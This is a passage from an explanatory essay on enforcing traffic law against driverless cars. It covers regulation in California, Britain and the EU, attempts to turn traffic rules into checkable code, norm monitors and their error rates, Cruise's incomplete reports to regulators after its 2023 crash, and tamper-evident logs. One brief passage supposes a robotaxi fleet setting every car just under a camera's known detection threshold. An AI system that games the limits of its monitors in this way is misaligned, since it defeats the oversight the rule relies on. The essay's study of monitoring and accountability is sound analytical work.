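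Private owners also complicate matters, because they could leave an update uninstalled. California therefore forbids the manufacturer to let the driving system operate on public roads until the car has the available updates.

### Britain's authorised entity

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for a self-driving car before it goes on the road. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. A vehicle that travels without anyone able to take over also needs a licensed operator. A person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives.

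The Act defines a "traffic infraction" as something the vehicle does that would have been an offence, or led to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. It defines driving "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing infractions. One illegal U-turn therefore does not show that a car has failed the test, since even a good system will occasionally break a rule. To show failure, the regulator would need to know how often infractions happen. Under the Munich team's standard, by contrast, a single bad moment in the trace defeats the proof.

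British ministers will be able to demand information from the company and require its staff to attend interviews. A company that gives false safety information or withholds relevant information can commit a crime, which is more serious if the hidden risk kills or seriously injures someone. The sanctions include fines, orders to comply or make up for harm, and the suspension or withdrawal of the authorisation. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn how to prevent them, not to assign blame.

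As written, this system is more complete than California's, because the regulator can fine a company without affecting its permission to operate. But California's is already running. In June 2025 the British government announced that pilots of driverless taxi and bus services could begin in spring 2026, and that it would implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

### How a presumption makes withheld evidence expensive

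The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 concerns compensation for people harmed by defective products, including software. It would not apply to an illegal turn that hurt nobody, but it offers a solution to a problem that every regulator of driverless cars faces, which is that the accused company holds the evidence.

Normally, an injured person claiming compensation has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Under the directive, once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

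Suppose that 100 people claim €200,000 each after crashes with driverless cars, that a software defect caused 30 of the crashes, and that no one can tell which without the company's logs. If the company can withhold the logs and the claimants have the burden of proof, it wins all 100 cases and pays nothing. Under the presumption, each log it withholds is likely to cost it €200,000, whatever the log contains, so it has a good reason to disclose the 70 logs that clear it. If it withholds the other 30, it will probably lose those cases anyway and pay €6 million in total.

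The presumption has less effect when disclosing a log would cost a company more than losing the case. A company might rather lose €200,000 than disclose a log that would lead to a recall of its whole fleet. California's approach may work better in such cases, because a company that refuses to answer the DMV can lose its permit.

A company could also avoid disclosing a log by never making one, since a court can order it to disclose only evidence it has. The directive partly addresses this. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused the harm. The court can then presume whichever of these the claimant has shown to be likely. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind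 of harm.

A duty to keep logs closes the gap more directly. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. This duty would cover a program that screens job applicants, but it mostly does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules.

Neither law helps claimants much yet. The directive covers only products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so a car sold in November 2026 would generally stay under the old rules even if it crashed in 2028. An amendment to the AI Act has delayed the logging duties for uses such as recruitment until December 2027.

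### Is one officer's word enough?

An officer's sighting is weak evidence compared with a good trace. The officer may have seen the car for three seconds, at night, from an angle at which a yellow light looked red. She also has to classify the manoeuvre on the spot. The company will produce any recording that clears the car, and an officer without a camera can answer it only from memory.

How much this matters depends on what the DMV does next. Under the formula a / (a + b), a low probability of a violation is enough to justify a low-cost response. Suppose that answering a question from the DMV costs a company $2,000 in staff time, and that failing to ask about a real fault causes $98,000 of harm on average. The DMV should then ask whenever the probability of a fault is above 2,000 / (2,000 + 98,000), or 2%, and an honest officer's report easily meets that standard.

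AB 1777's supporters intended the notices to accumulate. The California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2024) explained that, with enough data, the DMV could track vehicle safety better and adjust permits when necessary. If each notice has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that three notices are all wrong is one in a thousand. But if three officers relied on the same misleading sign, their errors would not be independent, and their notices would be little stronger evidence than one.

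A regulator also has to allow for how much each company drives. A company with six notices over one million miles has a worse record than one with 60 notices over 30 million, because it has six notices per million miles rather than two. The California DMV can calculate these rates because it requires quarterly mileage reports. SFMTA had asked for mileage by county and large city, which would have helped the DMV spot a car that drives well in Los Angeles and badly in San Francisco, but the adopted rules require only each vehicle's total miles.

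SFMTA also proposed that companies report every citation they receive from automated systems such as speed cameras, but the adopted rules for vehicles in service do not require this. The DMV could therefore learn that an officer thought a robotaxi was speeding, but not that a camera had measured one speeding.

### Fines as a cost of doing business

The other objection is that a company can pay the fines instead of fixing the problem. By September 2025 Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the committee's briefing. If it had to pay the maximum $10,000 fine once a month, the cost would be about one cent per trip. If preventing the obstruction took a $5 million software change, a company that cared only about money would keep paying the fines.

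A permit restriction is harder for a company to ignore than a fine. If a trip brings in $20 and the DMV halves the fleet for a month, the company could lose around $10 million, or about a thousand maximum fines. Unlike a fixed fine, the loss also grows with the size of the company. But passengers lose rides too, and some of them will travel with human drivers instead. If those drivers are more dangerous than the robotaxis, the restriction could make the roads less safe. The DMV therefore has reason to hesitate before restricting a company whose cars make illegal U-turns but rarely hurt anyone.

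In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San Jose State University, predicted that the new powers would force companies to improve. State senator Dave Cortese, who introduced SB 1246, thought they might not change much in the short term. The DMV has since used its permit powers against Waymo, but for a mistake like the one in San Bruno it still has no option between requesting a software fix and restricting the permit. A fine that rose with the number of repeated violations per million miles would provide an intermediate penalty and give the company a reason to fix a fault before it threatened the permit.

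## Whether general rules can be made precise enough to check

A fine that rises with the number of violations per million miles requires somebody to count the violations. Counting should be easiest for speed limits, which are among the most precise traffic rules. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) by asking 52 programmers to write software that issued speeding tickets.

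### Fifty-two programs for one drive

The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks to work with the speeds that a Toyota Prius had recorded on a commute and a data set of the speed limits. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", while another worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed.

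The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets for one hour-long drive ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, depending on the programmer. The programmers all had the same exact figures for speed and limit, but they had to decide what counts as one offence and how far over the limit a driver must be before it counts.

Suppose a car records its speed once a second and is over the limit for 600 seconds, spread over 12 stretches. In two of those stretches it exceeds the limit by more than 5 mph, but never by as much as 10.

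| What counts as one offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 600 |
| Each continuous stretch above the limit | 12 |
| Each stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 2 |
| Each trip with any speeding | 1 |
| Each stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

If the car recorded its speed ten times a second instead, the first method would produce 6,000 tickets. A company's fine would then depend on a sampling rate that an engineer probably chose for some other purpose.

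The range in the experiment overstates how much programmers disagree about any single instruction, because it combines groups that had different instructions. The programmers were also students with no legal training, and a traffic court would have thrown out 600 tickets for one commute. But a court can correct the count only if somebody challenges it. The experiment still shows that a numerical limit doesn't by itself determine how many violations to count.

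Deciding how much tolerance to allow is the harder of the two choices. Police usually allow drivers 5 to 10 mph over the limit, and some of the students who had implemented the letter of the law found their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no, and she would agree only if she could build in an exception for herself.

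On hills, the test car exceeded the speed limit even with its cruise control set to the limit. An autonomous car would therefore need either a small margin or a target speed below the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that enforcement would be lenient. It notes that red-light cameras often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost three metres in 0.2 seconds, so the grace period can determine whether barely missing the yellow light counts as an offence.

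The researchers recommended a careful specification, rigorous testing and code that outsiders can examine. They also warned against leaving the coding to contractors, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide details that look minor. Their advice is close to the institutional view, even though their experiment tested the sort of rule that should have needed no interpretation.

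### Other rules that are already numbers

Limits on driving time raise the same problem as speed limits. European rules let a lorry driver drive for nine hours a day, and for ten hours on up to two days a week. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) points out that whoever encodes these rules may be able to choose which week an extended driving period belongs to. Suppose a driver has ten-hour days on Tuesday and Thursday and then another that starts on Sunday evening and ends on Monday morning. She has broken the rule if the third belongs to the first week, but not if it belongs to the second, provided that she has no more than one other extended day that week. Even a tachograph accurate to the second would not settle which week it belongs to.

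According to the paper, if a coder picks one reading of a rule without giving reasons, the resulting decision may be arbitrary, and the public authority that relied on it may be liable. Explaining how the program works would not fix this, because the driver would still not know why the coder read the rule that way.

The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. The Italian electoral law turns votes into seats by arithmetic. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) ran every reading that the law's text allows as an algorithm on the complete data of the 2022 general election. The readings used the same vote totals and differed only in the order and manner of the calculations, but they gave some seats to different people, whom the study names.

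Writing such laws in code from the start would remove the choice of readings, but it would not guarantee a sensible rule, because a program can run without errors even when the rule in it is bad. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) collects cases, mostly from European traffic regulations, where numerical provisions produce results that nobody wanted, and notes that some of these could have gone unnoticed in code as well.

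Sometimes the people who automate a rule change it on purpose. Baseball's strike zone is a region of space above home plate, so a tracking system should be able to apply the rule exactly as written. *Inside Baseball* (2026) identifies a deliberate gap between the written rule and the version the sport's automated system enforces, even though the algorithm's call is final. A league can make that choice openly because it owns both the rule and the system, whereas a carmaker that quietly adjusted a traffic rule to suit its sensors would be changing a rule it doesn't own.

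The Italian study also suggests a practical method for traffic cases, which is to check the same trace against every defensible reading of a rule. If all the readings give the same verdict, the authority can proceed without resolving the ambiguity. If they differ, the difference shows which question of interpretation the authority has to settle first. In the safe-distance example, a 55-metre gap was lawful on two readings and unlawful on a third, but a 10-metre gap would have been unlawful on all three.

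### Do trained lawyers write the same code?

The West Point students were not lawyers, so their disagreement might only reflect a lack of training. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, gave a similar job to three legally trained research assistants, who converted parts of Australia's Copyright Act into a logic of if-then rules that allows for exceptions. (Bhuiyan and others have used the same logic for Australian traffic rules.)

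In the first week, the three coders separately encoded four provisions that allow people to use copyright material without permission, for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and reporting the news. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting in which they agreed on the key terms, then separately encoded three other provisions. They could spend up to seven and a half hours a week coding. The average similarity between their encodings was 4.27% in the first week and 57.64% in the second.

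These figures compare the text of the code rather than the verdicts it gives, so the first does not mean that the lawyers disagreed about 96% of copyright law. If one coder calls a condition "research use" and another calls it "dealing for the purpose of research or study", their code differs, but their verdicts might be identical. Agreeing on the terms removes such differences, which is probably why the meeting seemed to help so much. Conversely, two encodings that differ only in an "and" and an "or" would look almost the same but could give opposite answers.

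It is also hard to say how much of the increase came from the meeting, because the provisions changed between the weeks, the participants had another week of practice, and there was no comparison group without a meeting. There were only three participants. They had worked together before, and strangers might have done worse in both weeks.

Even after the meeting, the participants made different interpretive choices. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, attribute this to the complexity of interpreting statutes, differences in how finely people broke up the provisions, and the features of the coding language. Some of these difficulties can be resolved. For example, if a sign forbids "buses and lorries over 7.5 tonnes", it is unclear whether the weight applies to buses, but a court's ruling would settle this for every later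 coder. Witt and colleagues found that other difficulties, such as uncertainty about the facts to which a provision will apply, cannot be overcome in advance.

A mistake in such code can do great damage before anyone notices. Australia's "robodebt" system, which matched data automatically to find overpaid welfare recipients, contained legal errors. The government raised hundreds of thousands of incorrect debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

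Lawyers could check the code instead of writing it. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legislation, reports a test of this with French lawyers and an encoded part of US tax law. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, far more of the lawyers could follow the code, but many still said they could not certify that it "does exactly what the law says and nothing more". The paper attributes this to their unfamiliarity with American tax law. That is plausible, and a study with American tax lawyers would test it. Another possible explanation is that a careful lawyer will not certify any paraphrase of a statute as exact.

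Many people who encode laws have stopped trying to translate them literally. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a move towards strategies that treat encoding as interpretation from the start, which is a more accurate description of the work.

### German motorway rules on recorded traffic

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues in Munich encoded nine motorway rules and checked eight of them against recorded German traffic. They drew on the German traffic code, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers, and wrote each rule in ordinary language first so that lawyers could check it.

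They used metric temporal logic, which can express time limits as well as the "at every moment" of the earlier overtaking formulas. This let them add the exception for cut-ins that the older safe-distance rule lacked. The new formula is roughly:

G (same-lane ∧ vehicle-ahead ∧ ¬cut-in-during-last-3-seconds → safe-distance)

A car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead of it in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds.

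They also defined the "safety reasons" that justify braking, a term Rizaldi and Althoff had been unable to make precise in 2015. Under their definition, a car on an empty road brakes unnecessarily if it decelerates at more than 2 m/s². Behind another vehicle, it brakes unnecessarily if it has a safe distance and its deceleration exceeds that of the vehicle in front by more than 2 m/s².

The team ran the rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, each recorded for several seconds:

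| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not turn round or reverse | 100% |
| Leave a lane for emergency vehicles in a jam | 100% |
| All eight rules | 36.56% |

Almost two-thirds of these drivers therefore broke at least one rule within a few seconds. The share would presumably be higher over a whole journey.

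The violations were spread across many drivers, not concentrated among a few reckless ones. The failure rates for the individual rules add up to 65.27%, and 63.44% of vehicles failed at least one rule, so fewer than 2% can have broken two or more. The vehicles that were too close were almost entirely different from the ones that were too fast, possibly because the formula limits lorries to 80 km/h. Lorries may therefore account for many of the speeding violations and cars for many of the distance violations.

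Nobody in the recordings stopped, turned round or got into a jam, so the three perfect scores show that the formulas raised no false alarms, but not whether they would have caught a real U-turn.

### Are the drivers wrong or the formulas?

When 37% of vehicles fail a test for safe distance, the likely reasons, judging by the formula, are that many people drive too close and that the test is too strict.

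Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and braking of 10 m/s² for the car behind and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle in front. If both are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap is only about 11 metres. Most people would call anything less tailgating, and a human driver can't react in 0.3 seconds. With a reaction time of one second, the required gap would be 32 metres, and even more vehicles would have failed. The formula is therefore lenient for steady driving in a column, and the drivers who failed it there were following too closely.

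The formula is much stricter when one vehicle is catching up with another. A car travelling at 36 m/s (130 km/h) behind a lorry travelling at 24 m/s (86 km/h) needs a gap of 48 metres. If the driver moves out to overtake when she is 40 metres behind, more than three seconds before she would reach the lorry, the formula counts this as a violation, though many police officers would consider it ordinary overtaking. The figure of 37% doesn't distinguish drivers like her from tailgaters, and someone would have to look at the individual recordings to count each.

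The result also looks worse than the earlier test on Highway 101 in California, where 99.74% of data points showed a safe distance. Part of the difference comes from that test's assumed reaction time of zero. The earlier test also counted data points, whereas this result counts vehicles, and a vehicle complies only if it keeps a safe distance at every moment of its recording. If each vehicle had 100 independent moments, each with a 0.26% chance of being unsafe, about 23% of vehicles would fail. The true share would be lower because real moments are not independent, since a driver who is too close now will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later. Still, an authority could truthfully describe the same traffic as 99.74% safe or as containing a large minority of violators. It should decide whether to count moments or vehicles before it sets a penalty.

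For driverless cars, a comparison with human drivers may be more useful than the raw verdicts. Suppose the safe-distance formula fails 5% of a company's cars on a stretch of road where it fails 37% of human drivers. The company's cars probably keep a better distance than people do, even if the formula is somewhat too strict, because it is too strict for both. A regulator that wants to know how often a fleet breaks rules, as Britain's will, could use a checker this way before anyone had agreed on the right threshold, but it could not use the same checker to fine one car for one manoeuvre.

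The printed definitions contain an error, as those of 2015 did. Unnecessary braking is defined in the form "if the car is slowing down, then ...", and in logic such a statement is true whenever its first part is false. So by this definition, a car that is speeding up is braking unnecessarily. Replacing the "if ... then" with "and" would fix this. The software must have used a different definition from the printed one, since 95% of vehicles passed.

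More seriously, the definition mentions only other vehicles, so a car that brakes hard for a deer on an empty road counts as braking "unnecessarily".

Maierhofer and colleagues offer a different explanation of why traffic rules are vague. They think vague rules help courts decide cases without good evidence, and that an autonomous vehicle removes this need by recording its surroundings. The argument works well for speed and distance. Before radar, a court had to rely on someone's impression of how fast a car was going, and a rule against driving "too fast" suited that evidence. The argument is weaker for the deer, because a perfect recording would show the animal, the road and the exact deceleration, but the formula would still give the wrong answer because nobody considered deer when writing it.

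### Asking a language model instead

All of these projects turn the rule into code before applying it. An authority might hope to skip this step by asking a language model for a verdict based on the text of the rule and a description of what the car did. The verdict could take the deer into account even if no one had listed deer in advance.

A language model that applied a general rule directly would still have to interpret it, but the accused could not see or challenge the threshold it used. The model might apply different thresholds to two cars and mention neither in its explanation. Researchers also use language models to help write the formal version of a statute, and *One Vote, Several Parliaments* describes work in which this exposed defects that reading alone had missed. This seems a better use because a lawyer can inspect the formula before anyone uses it to decide a case.

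A test of a model as a judge of violations can also mislead if violations are more common in the test than in ordinary driving. Suppose a model gives the right answer for 95% of violations and 95% of lawful manoeuvres. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of the manoeuvres it flags will be violations. But if it reviews 10,000 manoeuvres from ordinary driving, of which 100 are violations, it will flag 95 violations and 495 lawful manoeuvres, so only 16% of its accusations will be true. At that rate, its verdict could justify a closer look at the recording but not a fine. The mix of cases affects the accusations of formal checkers and police officers in the same way.

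### Which rules are ready

Numerical limits are the closest to being checkable. A speed limit needs only a tolerance and a definition of what counts as one offence, and a public body could adopt both quickly. The driving-hours rule needs one sentence on how to treat shifts that cross midnight on Sunday. But there has been nobody with the authority to make these decisions before programmers make them by accident.

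Rules about position and movement can be checked in the usual cases. Maierhofer and colleagues define a U-turn as a heading that differs from the direction of the lane by more than 90 degrees. This definition would catch an ordinary U-turn on a motorway, but it would also catch a car that spun on ice, and it would miss one that turned around in a petrol station, provided the car joined each lane facing the right way. Both errors are rare and easy to see on video, so a person could review the flagged cases with little effort, though finding the missed ones would be harder.

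Thresholds for such rules don't transfer well between types of road. In the motorway rules, a car impedes traffic if nothing slow is ahead of it and it is driving at least 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the speed it could reasonably go. Police stopped Google's car for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, which is only about 5 m/s below the limit. Under the motorway threshold, a car on that street would impede traffic only if it drove at about 1.5 mph or slower. The formula would need a different figure for each type of road, and probably for each time of day.

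None of these studies has made a standard such as "reasonable care" checkable. The formulas for unnecessary braking and impeding traffic replace a standard with a measurable substitute that agrees with it most of the time. A substitute can still be useful if the authority treats passes and failures differently. The authority could presume that a car that passes drove properly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary, while a failure would only lead a person to review the recording. Companies would then have a clear target, and they would not be fined when a car brakes to avoid a deer.

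### An experiment that would settle it

The studies measure whether coders agree with each other, whether lawyers trust the code, and how often drivers violate the formulas. The dispute is about whether a checker's verdicts match a court's, but none of the studies compares the two on the same cases.

Such a comparison would not be hard to set up. Researchers could choose 400 recorded manoeuvres, half of them close to the thresholds, and show them to traffic judges, police officers and road-safety experts, who would each decide independently whether the driver had broken a particular rule. The checkers would process the same recordings. The judges would not need to read code, which avoids the problem the Catala team ran into. *Explainability by design* (2025) already does this on a small scale by testing each encoded provision against a set of scenarios.

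The researchers should first measure how often the judges agree. If two judges agree on 80% of the borderline cases, nobody can fairly demand that a checker agree with either of them on 95%. The researchers should also correct for agreement by chance, because two judges who each call 90% of manoeuvres lawful at random would agree 82% of the time.

The result could differ from rule to rule. If a checker agreed with the judges as often as they agreed with each other, there would be little reason not to rely on its interpretation of that rule. If the judges agreed with each other but not with the checker, engineers would have to change the formula. If the judges could not agree among themselves, the problem would be the rule itself, and a legislature or regulator would have to decide what it means before anyone was penalised for breaking it.

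## Whether the record of what the agent did can be trusted

Even a formula that applied traffic law exactly as judges do would give the wrong verdict on a false recording. A record can be wrong, it can leave out the part that matters, or the accused company can control what everyone else gets to see. Cryptography helps a good deal with the company's control over what others see, but much less with false or incomplete records.

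### Why an accurate monitor can usually be wrong

Suppose a monitoring system checks a million manoeuvres by a fleet, 100 of which are violations. If it catches 99% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful manoeuvres, it will report 99 violations and about 1,000 lawful manoeuvres, so only about 9% of its reports will be correct. In the earlier example, 16% of the language model's reports were correct, even though it was far less accurate, because violations were a hundred times more common.

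The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds. Before any report, the odds that a given manoeuvre is a violation are about 1 to 10,000. A report multiplies them by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

odds after = odds before × 0.99 / 0.001 = (1 / 10,000) × 990 ≈ 1 / 10

If a second monitor is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, its report multiplies the odds of a real violation by 990 again, to about 98 to 1. Both monitors will flag 98 of the real violations and about one lawful manoeuvre. The authority misses one more violation than it would with a single monitor, but 99% of the joint reports are right.

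Monitors that share a source of error corroborate each other much less than independent ones do. Suppose half of the false alarms come from an outdated map of speed limits that both monitors use. The second monitor will repeat about 500 of the first one's mistakes, and only 16% of the joint reports will be right. Two sensors on the same car can also share a faulty clock. A police officer at the kerb uses neither the car's map nor its clock, so her three-second view may be a better check on the car's log than another sensor on the car would be.

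Even a single report that is right only 9% of the time would clear the 2% threshold for asking the company a question.

A log can also accurately record the software's mistake. In October 2021, a test car run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, federal investigators found that the software could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location, which made the driving system shut itself down. An investigator who read only the software's log might have concluded that the location was wrong when it wasn't.

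### What a monitor can conclude when it sees only part of the event

A 2018 survey of norm monitoring by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith distinguishes work on erroneous monitors, which can report things that did not happen, from work on accurate monitors that see only part of what happens. An authority can rely more safely on the second kind, provided it lets the monitor return "undetermined".

The theory comes from Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*. They call a complete course of events a run, written r, and describe a monitor as a function m. The set m(r) contains every run that the monitor still considers possible after watching r. There are three verdicts:

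- violation, if every run in m(r) breaks the norm
- compliance, if every run in m(r) keeps it
- undecided, if some runs break it and others keep it

Suppose the monitor never rules out what really happened, so r is always in m(r). If every run in that set breaks the norm, then r does too, so the monitor never makes a false accusation, though it may leave many cases undecided. The monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate must sometimes rule out what really happened.

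A monitor of this kind can prove a violation that it did not observe. If one camera photographs a car at noon and another photographs it 10 km further on at 12:05, the car averaged 120 km/h. On a road with a limit of 100, every run that fits the two photographs includes some speeding. If the car took seven minutes, it averaged about 86 km/h and the verdict is undecided, because the car may have driven steadily or may have sped and then slowed down.

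Two monitors can settle a case that neither could settle alone, because an investigator can rule out any run that conflicts with either monitor's record. For example, a rule might require that exactly one of the driving software and a remote driver control the car at any time. One log shows whether the software was in control, and another shows whether the remote driver was. Each log alone is compatible with both a lawful and an unlawful situation, but together they show whether the rule was kept. Bulling and colleagues use an abstract example with the same structure. A single summary that records only whether both were in control at once would not be enough, since "no" could mean that one of them was driving or that nobody was. An authority should therefore ask a company for the separate logs.

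If no possible run of the agent fits both records, at least one record is wrong. An investigator who compares the two can therefore detect a contradiction, but not an event that both omit.

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) proposes changing the norm to suit the monitor. In its example, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph on a road with a 60 mph limit, and a camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. The camera catches the car at 80 but returns "undefined" for the other two, so it can never clear anyone of speeding. It could, however, perfectly check a norm against driving above 70. The paper gives a procedure for finding the checkable norm that leaves the fewest violations of the original norm undetected.

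Alechina and colleagues think that agents need to know which norms are actually in force so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. Telling them is fair, but risky when the agent is a fleet. A human driver who learned about the camera might drive at 68 now and then, whereas a company could set every car to 70. The authority would do better to keep the limit at 60 and get a second source of evidence, such as the speed the car recorded.

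### What the recorders in cars leave out

Most modern cars have an event data recorder that, when triggered by a collision, saves a few seconds of data on speed, braking, the accelerator and seat belts. The long-standing American standard requires data from the five seconds before the crash, but does not require the car's location, the colour of the traffic light or the positions of other vehicles.

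UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a second device called a data storage system for automated driving. It makes a timestamped entry when the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a serious failure. Its main use is to show whether the person or the system was driving. It does not have to record the car's path.

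Neither recorder would have helped the officers in San Bruno much. The illegal U-turn involved no collision, so it would not have triggered the first recorder, and the second would have shown only that the system was on.

The times of the entries also matter. Pony.ai's car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds after the driving system shut down. If a recorder had noted only that the system was off at impact, the software would have looked uninvolved. An entry showing when the system shut down would correct this.

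California requires a car to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. This data covers much more than either recorder does, because it shows what the car detected. But the worst part of an accident can come after the collision, as it did in San Francisco in October 2023.

### What Cruise told its regulators

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its system did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph.

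The next day, Cruise described the crash to three regulators without mentioning the dragging.

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes a meeting at which Cruise showed the DMV and the highway patrol a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of this from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage, and received it on 13 October.

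Cruise employees tried to show the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, a video that included the dragging, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The employees did not mention the dragging in their spoken summary, and Cruise omitted it from the written report that afternoon, which required details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report, and it left the dragging out of a later report too.

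The third regulator was the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers. A Cruise employee told a commission analyst by phone that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The commission received the full video on 19 October, two weeks after asking for video of the crash, according to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

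The sanctions were mostly for the disclosures:

| Authority | Sanction | For the driving? | For the disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended permits | Yes, because it found the cars unsafe for public operation | Yes, because Cruise misrepresented safety information |
| Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | No | Yes, at $7,500 for each of 15 days |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million and closer reporting for at least two years | No | Yes, for incomplete reports on this crash and others |
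| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | No | Yes, for a false report |

The California DMV announced in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it had suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for commercial service and one for testing. Its order lists the driving and the misrepresentation as separate grounds, so the suspension presumably could have survived even if Cruise had won a hearing on one of them. The Claims Journal (2024) reported that the California Public Utilities Commission imposed the largest penalty it could. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the commission had asked it to explain why it should not pay more. The three payments total about $2.1 million, and none of them was for running over or dragging the woman.

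Not all of these authorities had to show that Cruise meant to deceive them. According to its ruling, a company can break the commission's honesty rule by leaving out essential facts, whatever it intended, but the federal criminal charge alleged an intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The commission's approach suits a regulator that depends on the company for its facts, because an accidental omission misinforms the regulator as much as a deliberate one.

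None of this required altering the video. NHTSA had the whole recording within a day and discovered the omission by watching it. According to the text that Luu reproduces, the law firm that investigated for Cruise called it "fundamentally flawed" to assume that a video would tell regulators everything they needed to know. A better log would therefore not have fixed the problem at NHTSA, though it might have fixed the one at the DMV, which had no way of knowing that the video it watched was incomplete.

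### Making changes to a log visible

Most of the technical remedies begin with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one pixel of a video changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

A log can use these fingerprints to link its entries. If H is the hash function, then

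h₁ = H(entry₁), h₂ = H(entry₂, h₁), h₃ = H(entry₃, h₂)

and so on. Each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. If someone edits an old entry, every later link becomes invalid and a checking program can find the first break, as *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes such a log for AI agents, explains.

A chain of fingerprints cannot expose tampering if only the company holds it. The company could edit entry 400 out of 1,000, recompute the fingerprints from there onwards in a fraction of a second, and present a chain with no breaks. To detect the edit, someone else must hold a copy of the chain's last fingerprint, taken before the edit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes publishing such fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. This would prove that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not who made the record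 or whether that person had permission to act.

Digital signatures help to identify who made a record. The signer has a private key that nobody else knows, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A company that signs its car's log cannot easily deny later that the log came from it. But staff who can use the company's key can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. Engineers could keep the key from the staff by locking it inside a chip in the car, but the chip would still sign any data it received, including false data.

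A commitment is a way of fixing a fact in advance without revealing it. Suppose a regulator wants to be sure which software a fleet is running, and the company wants to keep that software secret. Before the cars go out, the company chooses a random number n and publishes

c = H(software, n)

After a crash, the company gives the investigator the software and the random number n. She computes the fingerprint and compares it with c. If they match, the company has not substituted a different version. The random number matters when the secret is easy to guess. Without it, an outsider could find a car's top speed setting by computing the fingerprint of every number from 1 to 200 and seeing which one matched c.

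Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using commitments this way in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), so that an organisation could show that it had applied one fixed policy to everyone and had not invented it afterwards. If a robotaxi company updated its software after an accident, a commitment would let an investigator confirm that she was testing the old version. It would not prove that the car had been running that version, because the company could commit to a cautious program and install one that drove faster, unless the car's hardware checked what it was loading.

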